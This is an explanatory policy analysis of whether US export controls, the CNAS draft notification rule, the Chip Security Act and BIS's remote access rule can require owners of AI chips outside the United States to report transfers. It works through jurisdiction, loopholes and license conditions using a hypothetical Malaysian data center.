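# Enforcing AI chip transfer notification on owners outside the United States

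## What would a transfer notification duty require of an owner abroad?

A transfer notification duty is a proposed rule that would require owners of controlled AI chips to tell the US government when the chips change owner or location. AI chips are the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and the United States restricts where they can be sent, mainly to keep them out of China. The notification duty itself would not require owners to get permission for a transfer, though a separate license requirement might apply.

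No general duty of this kind was in force in early December 2026. The closest things to one were a think tank's draft regulation and a bill that Congress seemed about to pass. Both would be difficult to enforce because many controlled chips belong to people and companies outside the United States, some of whom bought from a local distributor and have never dealt with an American agency. Whether anyone could make these owners report depends partly on what they would have to do.

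### The basic categories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR classify goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them fall under 4A090.

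Under the EAR, an export is a shipment from the United States to another country, a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. The EAR can require a license for any of these, so US law already applies to some deals in which no American takes part. It applies only to items "subject to the EAR". A chip made in Taiwan may qualify through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign-made goods because US technology, software or equipment went into making them.

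The example used throughout is a Malaysian data center company that buys 150 servers, each holding eight AI chips, from a distributor in Singapore in 2025. It needs no license. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have extended license requirements to most of the world, but it had already been rescinded, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported in October of that year. In 2027 the company sells the servers to a buyer in a third country. The company signed nothing with BIS when it bought them, and neither party to the resale is American. In a variant, the company makes the same purchase in 2027 under a BIS license, which lets the agency attach conditions before the servers arrive.

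### Why reporting is on the table

The argument for notification starts from smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. That is the median estimate, and the range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

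The number comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and collects the results. In the model's main smuggling route, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. The inputs for this route are the number of sellers in China and the chips each one sells per month. Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, based on press reports of about 70 advertising banned chips online, 25 of which reporters had verified. They assumed each seller moved 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month, or roughly 118,000 chips a year, which is consistent with a median in the low hundred thousands.

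The model also includes a larger-scale route, in which one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Each orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverts at least 40 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the shell-company route operated at scale in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

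They acknowledge that this estimate is extrapolated from press reports and online listings, and that they modeled the ways smuggling could succeed more than the ways it could fail. Their earlier forecast was also far lower. In October 2023 they gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, less than a tenth of their later median. The estimate is therefore best read as an order of magnitude. Within the shell-company route, most of the spread comes from sales per seller, which nobody outside the trade can observe and for which the top of the range is nearly sixty times the bottom. Reports of resales would narrow that range from at least one side, because BIS would know how many chips had entered the resale market and where each chip's reported trail stopped.

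*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

Existing law gives BIS little information about what happens to chips after the first sale. Exporters screen their direct customers, but chips often pass through distributors and resellers before reaching the final owner. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so knowing less can be safer for them. BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

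Journalists at *The Information* traced a case, retold by Grunewald and Fist, that shows how a transfer can go undetected. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, then rented space in a Malaysian data center to house the chips in case Nvidia staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

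A notification duty would hardly have made that shell company report its own transfer. But whoever sold it the chips would have had to file their serial numbers and the buyer's name and address. BIS could then have returned after the chips had left and asked a named company where they were. If any of them later turned up in China, the register would have shown their last reported owner. The scheme can therefore work even if the smuggler at the end of the chain reports nothing, as long as most of the others in the chain report honestly.

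### The draft rule

The CNAS paper includes draft text for a new section 743.7 of the EAR, headed "Advanced computing notification". Grunewald and Fist adapted it from an existing reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras, and they argue that BIS could adopt it with its current powers and budget.

The draft requires a report to BIS when more than 100 items under ECCN 4A090 change location or owner within any three-month period and the change involves a foreign location or entity. Whoever owned the items before the transfer must file the report. In the Malaysian example, that is the data center company, since the Singapore distributor is no longer involved by 2027.

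The company would email BIS a purchase order, if one exists, and a spreadsheet with a row for each item. Each row gives:

- the serial number, product name and ECCN, and whether the owner has declared the item lost;
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner;
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the place where the item will now sit;
- the dates on which the transaction should begin and end.

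The entry for the site's operator matters because chip owners often rent space in other people's data centers. A buyer's registered office may be only a mailing address at a law firm, but officials can visit the operator at the data center.

The report is due by the last day of the month after the month of the transfer. A data center that sells chips on March 1, 2027, has until April 30 to report the sale. Grunewald and Fist describe the deadline as a month in their summary of the proposal, but under the draft text it can be almost two. The chips in the Malaysian shell-company case stayed in their rented racks for only weeks, so a report filed on the last permitted day might have reached BIS after they were gone. The spreadsheet calls for "expected" dates, which would suit a report filed in advance, but the draft does not require the owner to file before the transfer.

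What an owner must report depends mainly on the definitions of a location change and an ownership change. A location change is any movement of an item from one address to another, including between two buildings of the same company. Temporary moves for exhibition or testing also count unless an exemption applies. An ownership change is any transfer of ownership between entities, including gifts and sales between affiliates, even if the item doesn't move. Loans and leases do not count as ownership changes, but a merger or acquisition may if it gives a new entity control of the item.

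These definitions do not match the existing categories in the EAR. The table applies both the definitions and the categories to the 150 servers, assuming the rule is in force and covers any change of location or ownership abroad.

| What happens to the servers | Category under the EAR | Report due under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| The Singapore distributor sells and ships them to Malaysia | Reexport | Yes, from the distributor |
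| The data center company moves them to its other building across town | None, if user and use stay the same | Yes |
| The company leases them, in place, to another Malaysian firm | In-country transfer, if the lessee becomes the end user | No |
| The company sells them, in place, to another Malaysian firm | In-country transfer, if the buyer becomes the end user | Yes |
| The company sells and ships them to a third country | Reexport | Yes |

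A data center company could lease all 150 servers to another firm for five years without filing anything, as long as the servers stayed where they were, even though moving its own servers across a street would require it to send BIS a spreadsheet. Leasing is common in this market, and a duty to report every lease would overwhelm the agency. But a buyer who wanted to stay off the register could ask for a long lease instead of a sale.

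The draft also covers only changes, so an owner who bought machines before the rule took effect and keeps them where they are never has to declare them. BIS would begin with an empty register and fill it only as chips moved.

### What the draft leaves unclear

The reporting threshold depends on what counts as an "item." ECCN 4A090 covers both computers and the assemblies inside them, so an item could be a card carrying one chip or a server holding eight. Moving thirteen eight-chip servers is enough to trigger a report if each card counts as an item, but if each server counts as one, an owner can move 100 servers, or 800 chips, every three months without reporting. That is roughly 3,200 chips a year, more than the whole order in the Malaysian shell-company case.

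If the company sells all 150 servers at once, it exceeds the threshold whether each server or each card counts as an item. If it sells 75 in January and 75 in June, and each server is one item, it never has to report. The requirement to list the most tamper-resistant serial number "present and inspectable on the device" does not settle which one counts, since cards and servers both carry serial numbers. The draft also does not specify whose transfers count toward the 100. Companies under common control might have to add their transfers together, or might be able to keep each affiliate just under the threshold.

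Even the stricter count could miss small traders. News reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply that sellers averaged about 200 smuggled chips a year, or 50 a quarter. If the lots that supply those sellers are equally small, each lot falls below the threshold however BIS counts.

The word "exports" creates a worse problem for owners abroad. The trigger refers to changes of location or ownership involving a foreign place or entity, which plainly describes a resale from Malaysia to a third country. But the paragraph on what a report must contain applies to "each export", and the paragraph on timing applies the whole requirement to "exports made on or after" a date that BIS would fill in. A sale between two foreign firms is a reexport or an in-country transfer rather than an export. Servers assembled in Taiwan and shipped to Singapore may never have been in the United States.

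The narrow meaning is probably unintentional, because Grunewald and Fist say elsewhere in the paper that the requirement should cover exports, reexports and ownership transfers. But a foreign company facing a penalty would have good reason to insist on the narrow meaning.

The word "exports" also makes it unclear whether the duty covers older chips. If it loosely means any reportable change, the Malaysian company must report its 2027 resale, regardless of when it bought the servers. If it means the shipment that first sent the servers abroad, the duty never covers anything shipped before the start date, including the 150 servers. BIS could fix both problems by replacing "exports" with "transfers" and adding a sentence on items already overseas. It would then have to defend imposing a new duty on people who bought when none existed.

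The paper also leaves some doubt about who must report. Its body puts the duty on "anyone who initiates a transaction", which could be a buyer, while the draft text puts it on the prior owner. The draft version is easier to administer because every transferred chip has a prior owner. Its weakness is that it relies on the party giving up the chips. After the sale, the Malaysian company may have no chips left, no wish to buy more, and little reason to care what BIS thinks of it.

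Grunewald and Fist expect small foreign distributors to comply because failing to notify would violate the EAR and bring heavy penalties. BIS could also place an offender on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that may not receive specified US-controlled items without a license, and advise Nvidia to stop supplying it. They acknowledge that BIS finds it harder to penalize violators with no presence in the United States. The threat is serious for a distributor that hopes to keep trading in Nvidia hardware, but much weaker for a company that is selling its assets and leaving the business.

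### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In late June 2026, he offered a version of it as an addition to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that go to, or change hands within, a foreign country. The mechanism could be software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. It could also be a periodic on-site audit, or a periodic attestation that every chip is accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable.

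For owners abroad, the enforcement powers matter more. Commerce could verify the ownership and location of a covered product that has gone abroad, in whatever way the Secretary thinks appropriate. It could also keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user. It could demand the information needed for that record from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or exports a product bound for a foreign country, takes part in a licensed transfer of it, or is involved in its "physical security" or "oversight". Refusal would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act. The bill covers chips under ECCN 3A090 as well as servers and assemblies under 4A090, so it avoids one gap in the CNAS draft, which omits bare chips.

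This would let Commerce build the same register that the draft rule aims at, but only by requesting the information. The Malaysian company must report without being asked under the CNAS draft, whereas under the bill it could wait for a letter. Commerce would first have to learn that the company existed, perhaps by asking Nvidia and then the Singapore distributor. Once the company resells, it is surely involved in a "sale". A company that only owns and runs the servers is harder to place, because the list includes neither "owner" nor "buyer", and Commerce would have to rely on "physical security" or "oversight".

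The June text does not require anyone to report a transfer. The final rule "may include" a duty to inform BIS when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a prohibited destination, or when there is evidence of tampering. An ordinary lawful resale would not trigger this duty. An earlier version went further and required exporters to report credible information about diversion, including a change in a product's location, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Huizenga. That duty did not extend to later owners.

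When Commerce proposes its regulations, the bill requires it to clarify how they can apply in countries with data privacy laws or data localization laws, which restrict sending certain data out of the country. Commerce must also provide flexibility where those laws call for a different approach, and seek public comment on which persons the requirement covers and how companies should share information securely. The bill's instructions on foreign law cover only laws about data, but a host state (the country where the chips are) could object to the reporting itself.

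Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, audits need only be "periodic", which would let an owner prepare for the visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Malaysian broker's rented racks support the criticism, and the June text still says "periodic".

### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The Act then became a candidate for inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the defense bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

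Filing an amendment does not put it in the bill, and the clearer evidence of support came from the Senate. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July 15 news report posted on the senator's website, reported that the Chip Security Act was in the manager's amendment, the package of changes that a bill's leaders propose together.

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. Faisal wrote the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act, and that the text of the defense package could appear within days. The same week, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips)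 outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors. This requirement is company policy and would stand whether or not the bill passed.

As of December 4, the Act was likely to become law but had not yet done so, and its final wording was not public. A late reversal would have a precedent. In October 2025 the Senate passed a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, as part of its defense bill, Washington Technology reported. Two months later, lawmakers kept it out of the final package, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

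If the Act passed in December 2026, owners abroad would not start reporting immediately. The June timetable would give Commerce 270 days, until about September 2027, to propose regulations and a year, until about December 2027, to issue a final rule. The powers to verify ownership and demand information have no start date of their own, but the Secretary holds them for "carrying out" the part of the Act that those regulations implement. If the Malaysian company sold its servers in the spring of 2027, it could well complete the sale before Commerce had decided whom the rules covered.

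## On what legal basis can US law bind an owner in another country?

The Malaysian company has never dealt with BIS, but that alone does not put it outside US law. Congress can make a law that applies to a sale in Malaysia, even though American officials have no right to go there and enforce it. A notification duty depends on Congress's power to make such a law, but it will have little effect on an unwilling owner unless the US can also enforce it.

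### Making a rule and enforcing it

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, describes three kinds of jurisdiction in its *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018). The Restatement is not law, but American courts often rely on it. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of its courts to hear a case against someone. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance.

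According to the Restatement, international law allows a state to make rules for conduct, including conduct abroad, if it has a "genuine connection" to what it regulates. The usual connections are that the conduct takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, that the person acting or the person harmed is its national, or that the conduct threatens its security. A state may enforce its rules on its own territory, but it needs another state's consent to enforce them in that state.

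So the United States might validly require the Malaysian company to report a resale and still have no right to search its offices, seize its servers or collect a fine from its bank in Kuala Lumpur.

Demands for information do not fit neatly under either of the two powers. In *FTC v. Compagnie de Saint-Gobain-Pont-à-Mousson* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Federal Trade Commission could not serve a subpoena on a French company by registered mail to Paris. Congress had not authorized that method of service, and the court regarded serving a subpoena, unlike giving notice of a lawsuit, as compulsion on French soil.

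The CNAS draft has an advantage here because a regulation that requires everyone to report is an ordinary use of the power to make rules. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce send a demand to a particular company and treat refusal as a violation, which looks more like the French subpoena. Congress can provide the missing authorization by passing the Act, but the host state could still object.

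### Why the law follows the chip

US export control law applies abroad mainly through the goods. Most other laws that apply abroad depend on who is acting, as when the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. The Export Control Reform Act requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". A separate paragraph on activities connected with things like nuclear weapons and missiles applies only to US persons.

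Congress knew how to limit a control to Americans but did not limit the controls on items that way. If the servers are subject to US jurisdiction, the Malaysian company cannot use its nationality as a defense under the Act.

It is less obvious whether the chips are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), since they may never have been in the United States. The Act leaves the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide which items qualify. The current chip controls began with a rule of October 7, 2022, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised. For chips made abroad, the important provision is section 734.9(h) of the EAR, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

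That rule has a test for the product and a test for where it is going. The product must perform well enough to meet the specifications for advanced chips or for the computers that contain them. It must also have one of two production links to the United States:

- it is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR; or
- it comes from a plant in which the whole plant, or a major component of it, is the direct product of specified US technology or software.

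For example, Nvidia's engineers design the H100 in large part with American chip-design software. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in Taiwan with equipment from several suppliers, including American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Either link could be enough for US law to apply to the chip, even though TSMC isn't American and even if no part of the finished chip comes from the United States.

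The destination test used to be the harder one to meet. Before 2025, section 734.9(h) covered foreign-made chips only if they were going to certain listed countries, or to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Malaysia was not listed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the test to the whole world, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. For the next year and a half, it was unclear how much of the rule still applied. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

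This settles a question that was unclear when the Malaysian company bought the servers. If they came from Taiwan through Singapore in the summer of 2025, the company could have argued then that US law covered them only under a rule that BIS had disowned. It will not be able to argue that about a resale in 2027, because the regulations in force at the time of the resale determine whether it is subject to the EAR.

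US law also requires a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that this older requirement still applies despite its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The Malaysian company therefore already needs permission from BIS if its buyer is a subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

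### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its claims over owners abroad with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on November 19, while the agency collected comments. The rule addresses Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips but can rent them in other countries.

Until then BIS had not regulated such rentals. It issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese firm could therefore lawfully use chips in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to it in China. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence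 Technology* (2026), BIS presented the change as a way to stop people from circumventing existing limits on shipments, and credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

Under the new section 744.24, a party needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so an owner cannot avoid the license requirement by not asking.

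"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table converts the threshold into numbers of Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds without the shortcut for data that contains many zeros.

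| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | about 2,400 | 301 |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 |
| B200 (2024) | about 36,000 | about 334 | 42 |

If the Malaysian company's 150 servers hold H100s, their total TPP is about 19 million. The company could let a Chinese customer use up to 94 of them without a license under this section. If the servers held B200s, the limit would be 41.

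Spreading the customer across several buildings may not avoid the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and work as a unified whole over a network. An owner also cannot rely on the EAR's usual allowance for foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American content.

### Owners who were not party to the original sale

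Under Section 744.24, if a data center starts to provide significant computing power to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get a license. Morrison Foerster reads this requirement as applying even if the person who has the chips took no part in the original transaction.

Say the Malaysian company rents its machines to a local bank for a year and then lets the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software firm use 100 of the H100 servers. The servers stay in the same racks and the company still owns them, but the change in their use makes this an in-country transfer. The company must now apply to an agency it has never dealt with, because of a change that its distributor in Singapore may know nothing about.

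This rule is the closest thing in force to the duty that Grunewald and Fist propose. A later event triggers it, and it applies directly to an owner abroad who never signed anything with BIS. It is stricter in one respect, because the owner must get permission and BIS can refuse. It would be odd if BIS could require a license application from this company but could never require a report. The rule shows what BIS believes it has the authority to do, but it is only weeks old, and no court has had time to confirm that authority.

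The rule also covers data centers that were already serving such customers when BIS published it. If they want to continue, they have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can carry out a threat to cut off a company's next order of chips without going to a Malaysian court. It also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with similar measures, including import restrictions and tighter licensing. American officials can carry out all of these threats at home, within the limits that the Restatement describes.

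The rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments are more doubtful. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable". If those deployments already needed licenses, some existing owners may have been involved in violations for years.

One likely dispute is over the meaning of "for" in the existing controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security called its new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which already required a license to export or transfer chips "for entities headquartered in" the listed places. If "for" refers to the intended user, chips sent to Malaysia to serve a Chinese tenant may have needed a license all along, but they did not if it refers to the company that receives the hardware.

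The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the narrower reading. An owner who relied on them could fairly complain if BIS now treated the rental itself as a violation. BIS would have a better case if someone arranged the original shipment on a Chinese company's behalf, with the local owner as a front. The 90-day period also fits better with the view that most of these services were lawful before November, since it gives data centers time to seek permission to continue.

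### Do BIS's existing powers cover notification?

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS two powers that seem designed for this purpose. BIS can require US and foreign persons to provide information it needs to carry out the Act. It can also require advance notice of an export, reexport or in-country transfer instead of requiring a license.

The notice power suits a resale that needs no license, but BIS can use it only to require notice before the item moves. The CNAS draft allows a report weeks afterward. BIS would have to require the report before the transfer or rely on the broader information power instead.

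The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already imposed reporting duties on companies abroad by regulation. In January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended part 743 of the EAR, where Grunewald and Fist would also put their duty. Chip factories, most of which are outside the United States, must report to BIS on certain chip designers whose products they make. The precedent is useful but limited, because factories that supply this information can more easily avoid a presumption that a chip is subject to strict controls. The November rule similarly exempts US-headquartered companies from its new license requirement for five countries, including Malaysia, if certain reports are made. The CNAS draft offers no such benefit to an owner who resells chips.

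A more basic difficulty is that notification would cover events the Act does not clearly control. An in-country transfer is a change in end use or end user, so moving the servers to another building across town does not count as one. Two deals show how a change of ownership can also fall outside the definition.

**A sale and leaseback.** The Malaysian company needs cash, so it sells the 150 servers to an investment fund in Kuala Lumpur and leases them back the same day. The fund now owns the chips, but the company still runs them for the same customers. The CNAS draft would require a report of the change in ownership. The sale is not a transfer under the EAR, because the end use and end user have not changed.

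A foreign investor might buy the company's shares while the company keeps its name, staff and servers. The draft may treat this sale as an ownership change if the investor gains control of the chips. The sale is hard to call a change of end user, because the same legal entity still uses the chips. But if the new parent is Chinese, the headquarters rule could cover later shipments and transfers.

These cases matter because lenders and investors finance AI data centers on a large scale, and their contracts can pass title to someone who will never handle the servers. An official looking for a missing chip would want to know where it is even more than who owns it. A smuggler might well move chips to another building before taking them out of the country.

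BIS can argue that it can't police reexports and in-country transfers without knowing who has the chips and where they are. That would make a report of a sale and leaseback "necessary" to carry out the Act, even though the deal itself needs no permission. The EAR already restrict bare sales and storage, but only in connection with a violation. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell, store, finance or move an item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A duty to report every lawful change of title would go much further.

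The argument is stronger for requiring owners to report addresses than title, because an inspector who arrives at an empty building cannot check anything. Which fund holds title to leased servers matters less, at least until the lease ends or the borrower defaults. BIS could also write a narrower rule that covers only reexports and in-country transfers. This would be much safer legally but would miss the moves and financing deals above.

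### Could a regulation do it without a new law?

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court applied this presumption separately to different parts of the federal racketeering law. It held that some of the offenses at issue could cover conduct abroad, but that private plaintiffs could sue only over injuries suffered in the United States.

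The presumption should give BIS little trouble with ordinary resales. A reexport by definition happens between foreign countries, and Congress expressly included foreign persons. The information power mentions foreign persons too. A challenger would have a better argument about the sale and leaseback. The challenger would say that Congress clearly extended the Act to reexports and in-country transfers but gave no clear sign that BIS could collect reports on foreign deals that are neither. The phrase "foreign persons" identifies who must provide information but doesn't specify which events abroad BIS may ask about.

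Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute just because it is reasonable, so a reasonable reading alone would not be enough for BIS to win.

Challengers could also argue from recent bills that the Export Control Reform Act does not already authorize a notification rule, though this argument seems fairly weak. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to amend the Act to cover remote access to controlled technology. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, noted that BIS did not then regard cloud computing services as exports. Challengers could say the House would not have seen a need to amend the Act if it already let BIS regulate remote access. They could say the same about notification, since the Chip Security Act would expressly let Commerce verify ownership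 and keep records of location. But legislators often spell out a power to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is little evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

The rule may never be challenged in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions normally used to ask a court to review a regulation. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, most likely while fighting a penalty. But a Malaysian firm with no business in the United States would more likely ignore the rule than pay US lawyers to contest it.

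Foreign governments can object to US jurisdiction regardless of what an American court decides. The origin of goods is not among the usual connections listed in the Restatement, and a sale between two Malaysian companies involves no American person or territory. On this view, the use of American software to design a chip several years earlier gives the US no more reason to control the chip than an American engine would give it to control a secondhand fishing boat. European governments made a similar objection in 1982, when Washington tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

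The US government can argue that its jurisdiction rests on more than the chips' origin. The protective principle allows states to act against some threats from abroad, and the effects on American security could be substantial if advanced chips reach the Chinese military. This argument is strongest for a sale that is likely to end in China. It is weaker for a Malaysian bank that buys twenty servers from its neighbor, because the connection to American security is that a small fraction of such sales might also supply that military. However, reporting is a light burden, since the bank can go ahead with the purchase without waiting for US approval.

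Companies have often complied regardless of this dispute. TSMC stopped taking new orders from the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, after the United States extended its foreign direct product controls to chips made for Huawei. But TSMC needs American equipment, so its decision is better evidence of American leverage than of international agreement about the law. China has also asserted jurisdiction based on origin. In October 2025 it announced license requirements for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended them the following month. American officials protested the requirements, but such objections are harder to defend while the United States treats origin as a sufficient basis for regulating chips abroad.

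### The Malaysian resale

When the company sells 150 servers to a buyer in a third country in 2027, the foreign direct product rule makes the chips subject to the EAR, even if they all came from Taiwan. Shipping them across a border is a reexport, and the Export Control Reform Act covers reexports by foreign persons. BIS could therefore require a report of the sale by regulation, without a new law, and would probably win if the company challenged the requirement in an American court. The rule would have to refer to reexports, which the CNAS draft does not do clearly.

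The duty would apply to the resale, so it wouldn't matter that the company bought the servers in 2025, before any duty existed. Section 744.24 similarly applies to a change of use after the chips have arrived. BIS would have more trouble penalizing the company for failing to report the purchase itself.

If the company sells the servers, without moving them, to another Malaysian firm that will run them, the result is similar because the end user changes. If it sells them to the investment fund and rents them back, BIS must rely instead on its power to collect information, and the company has a reasonable argument that it does not have to report the sale. The Chip Security Act's power to verify ownership would weaken that argument, but the June text would not by itself require a report of every change of title.

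BIS may already have a legal right to some of the information. The EAR require participants in covered transactions, including those outside the United States, to keep records for five years and produce them on request. But BIS would have to know whom to ask. An exporter shipping from the United States generally files shipment details with the government, while a company reselling servers from Malaysia files nothing equivalent.

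If the company ignores both the duty and the request, the United States has a strong legal position but limited power to enforce it in Malaysia. BIS can bring a case against the company in the United States and restrict its access to American technology, but it cannot make Malaysian officials inspect the company's records unless Malaysia agrees.

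## How can export licenses carry reporting duties to buyers and later owners?

BIS can set reporting terms before chips ship because the company still needs a license. The agency has much less to offer a company that already has its servers. A license can therefore require a buyer to report even if that buyer has never dealt with an American agency. Reporting is harder to require after a resale, because the next owner has signed nothing, and for the many chips that went abroad without a license.

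### From the application to the buyer's signature

In one version of the Malaysian example, the company buys its 150 servers in 2027 and needs a license. If the servers come from Taiwan through the distributor in Singapore, the shipment is a reexport. BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on license applications, allows a foreign company to apply for a reexport license itself or through an American agent, whereas only a person in the United States may apply for a license to export from the United States. The applicant here would probably be the distributor, so the party mainly responsible to BIS might also be abroad.

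The application must name every party to the deal, including the ultimate consignee (the main party abroad that receives the goods) and the end user. The Malaysian company is both. BIS may also require a signed statement from the company. The regulations routinely require such documents only for certain applications, mostly for China, Hong Kong and some weapons, but BIS can require one for any application case by case. On the standard form, BIS-711, the buyer describes what it will do with the goods, agrees not to dispose of them in ways that contradict that description, and promises to tell the exporter if its plans change.

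Part 748 makes consignee certifications on BIS's forms part of the EAR, so if the company signs a false one, it violates US regulations and may also breach a contract. Part 764, which covers violations, extends to false statements that reach BIS through someone else, so the company is liable even if a distributor filed its form.

Part 764 also treats a certification as continuing, so anyone who has made one must notify BIS in writing if the facts or their intentions materially change. If the Malaysian company certified that it would run the servers itself at an address in Johor, and later decides to sell them, it arguably has to tell BIS before the servers move. This duty is already a kind of transfer notification, but it depends on what the company certified. If the company promised only to keep the servers away from prohibited users, a lawful resale would not contradict its certification.

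BIS could use a license condition to require the buyer to report any sale, lease or move of the servers within ten days, with serial numbers. Under part 750, the license holder must send the conditions in writing to the parties they apply to and, if the license requires it, collect their written acknowledgments.

The table shows who is responsible at each step, assuming the distributor holds the license and BIS asks the company for a signed statement.

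| Step | Who must act | Who is liable for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Application (part 748) | The distributor names the parties and describes the deal | The distributor, and anyone who gave it false facts for BIS |
| Buyer's statement (parts 748 and 764) | The company certifies its plans and reports material changes | The company |
| Passing on the conditions (part 750) | The distributor sends them to the company | The distributor |
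| Reports after delivery (parts 750 and 764) | Whoever the condition names | That party, and the distributor too unless the license assigns the duty elsewhere |
| Records (part 762) | The distributor and the company | Each for its own records |

The distributor, as the license applicant, has its own duty under Part 748 to tell BIS about material changes in the facts of the transaction. This duty lasts as long as the license is valid, usually four years, even after the last shipment. But the distributor could argue that its transaction ended at delivery and that a resale in 2029 is a different one. It also may not hear about the resale. A license condition that names the Malaysian company and lists the events it must report avoids both problems.

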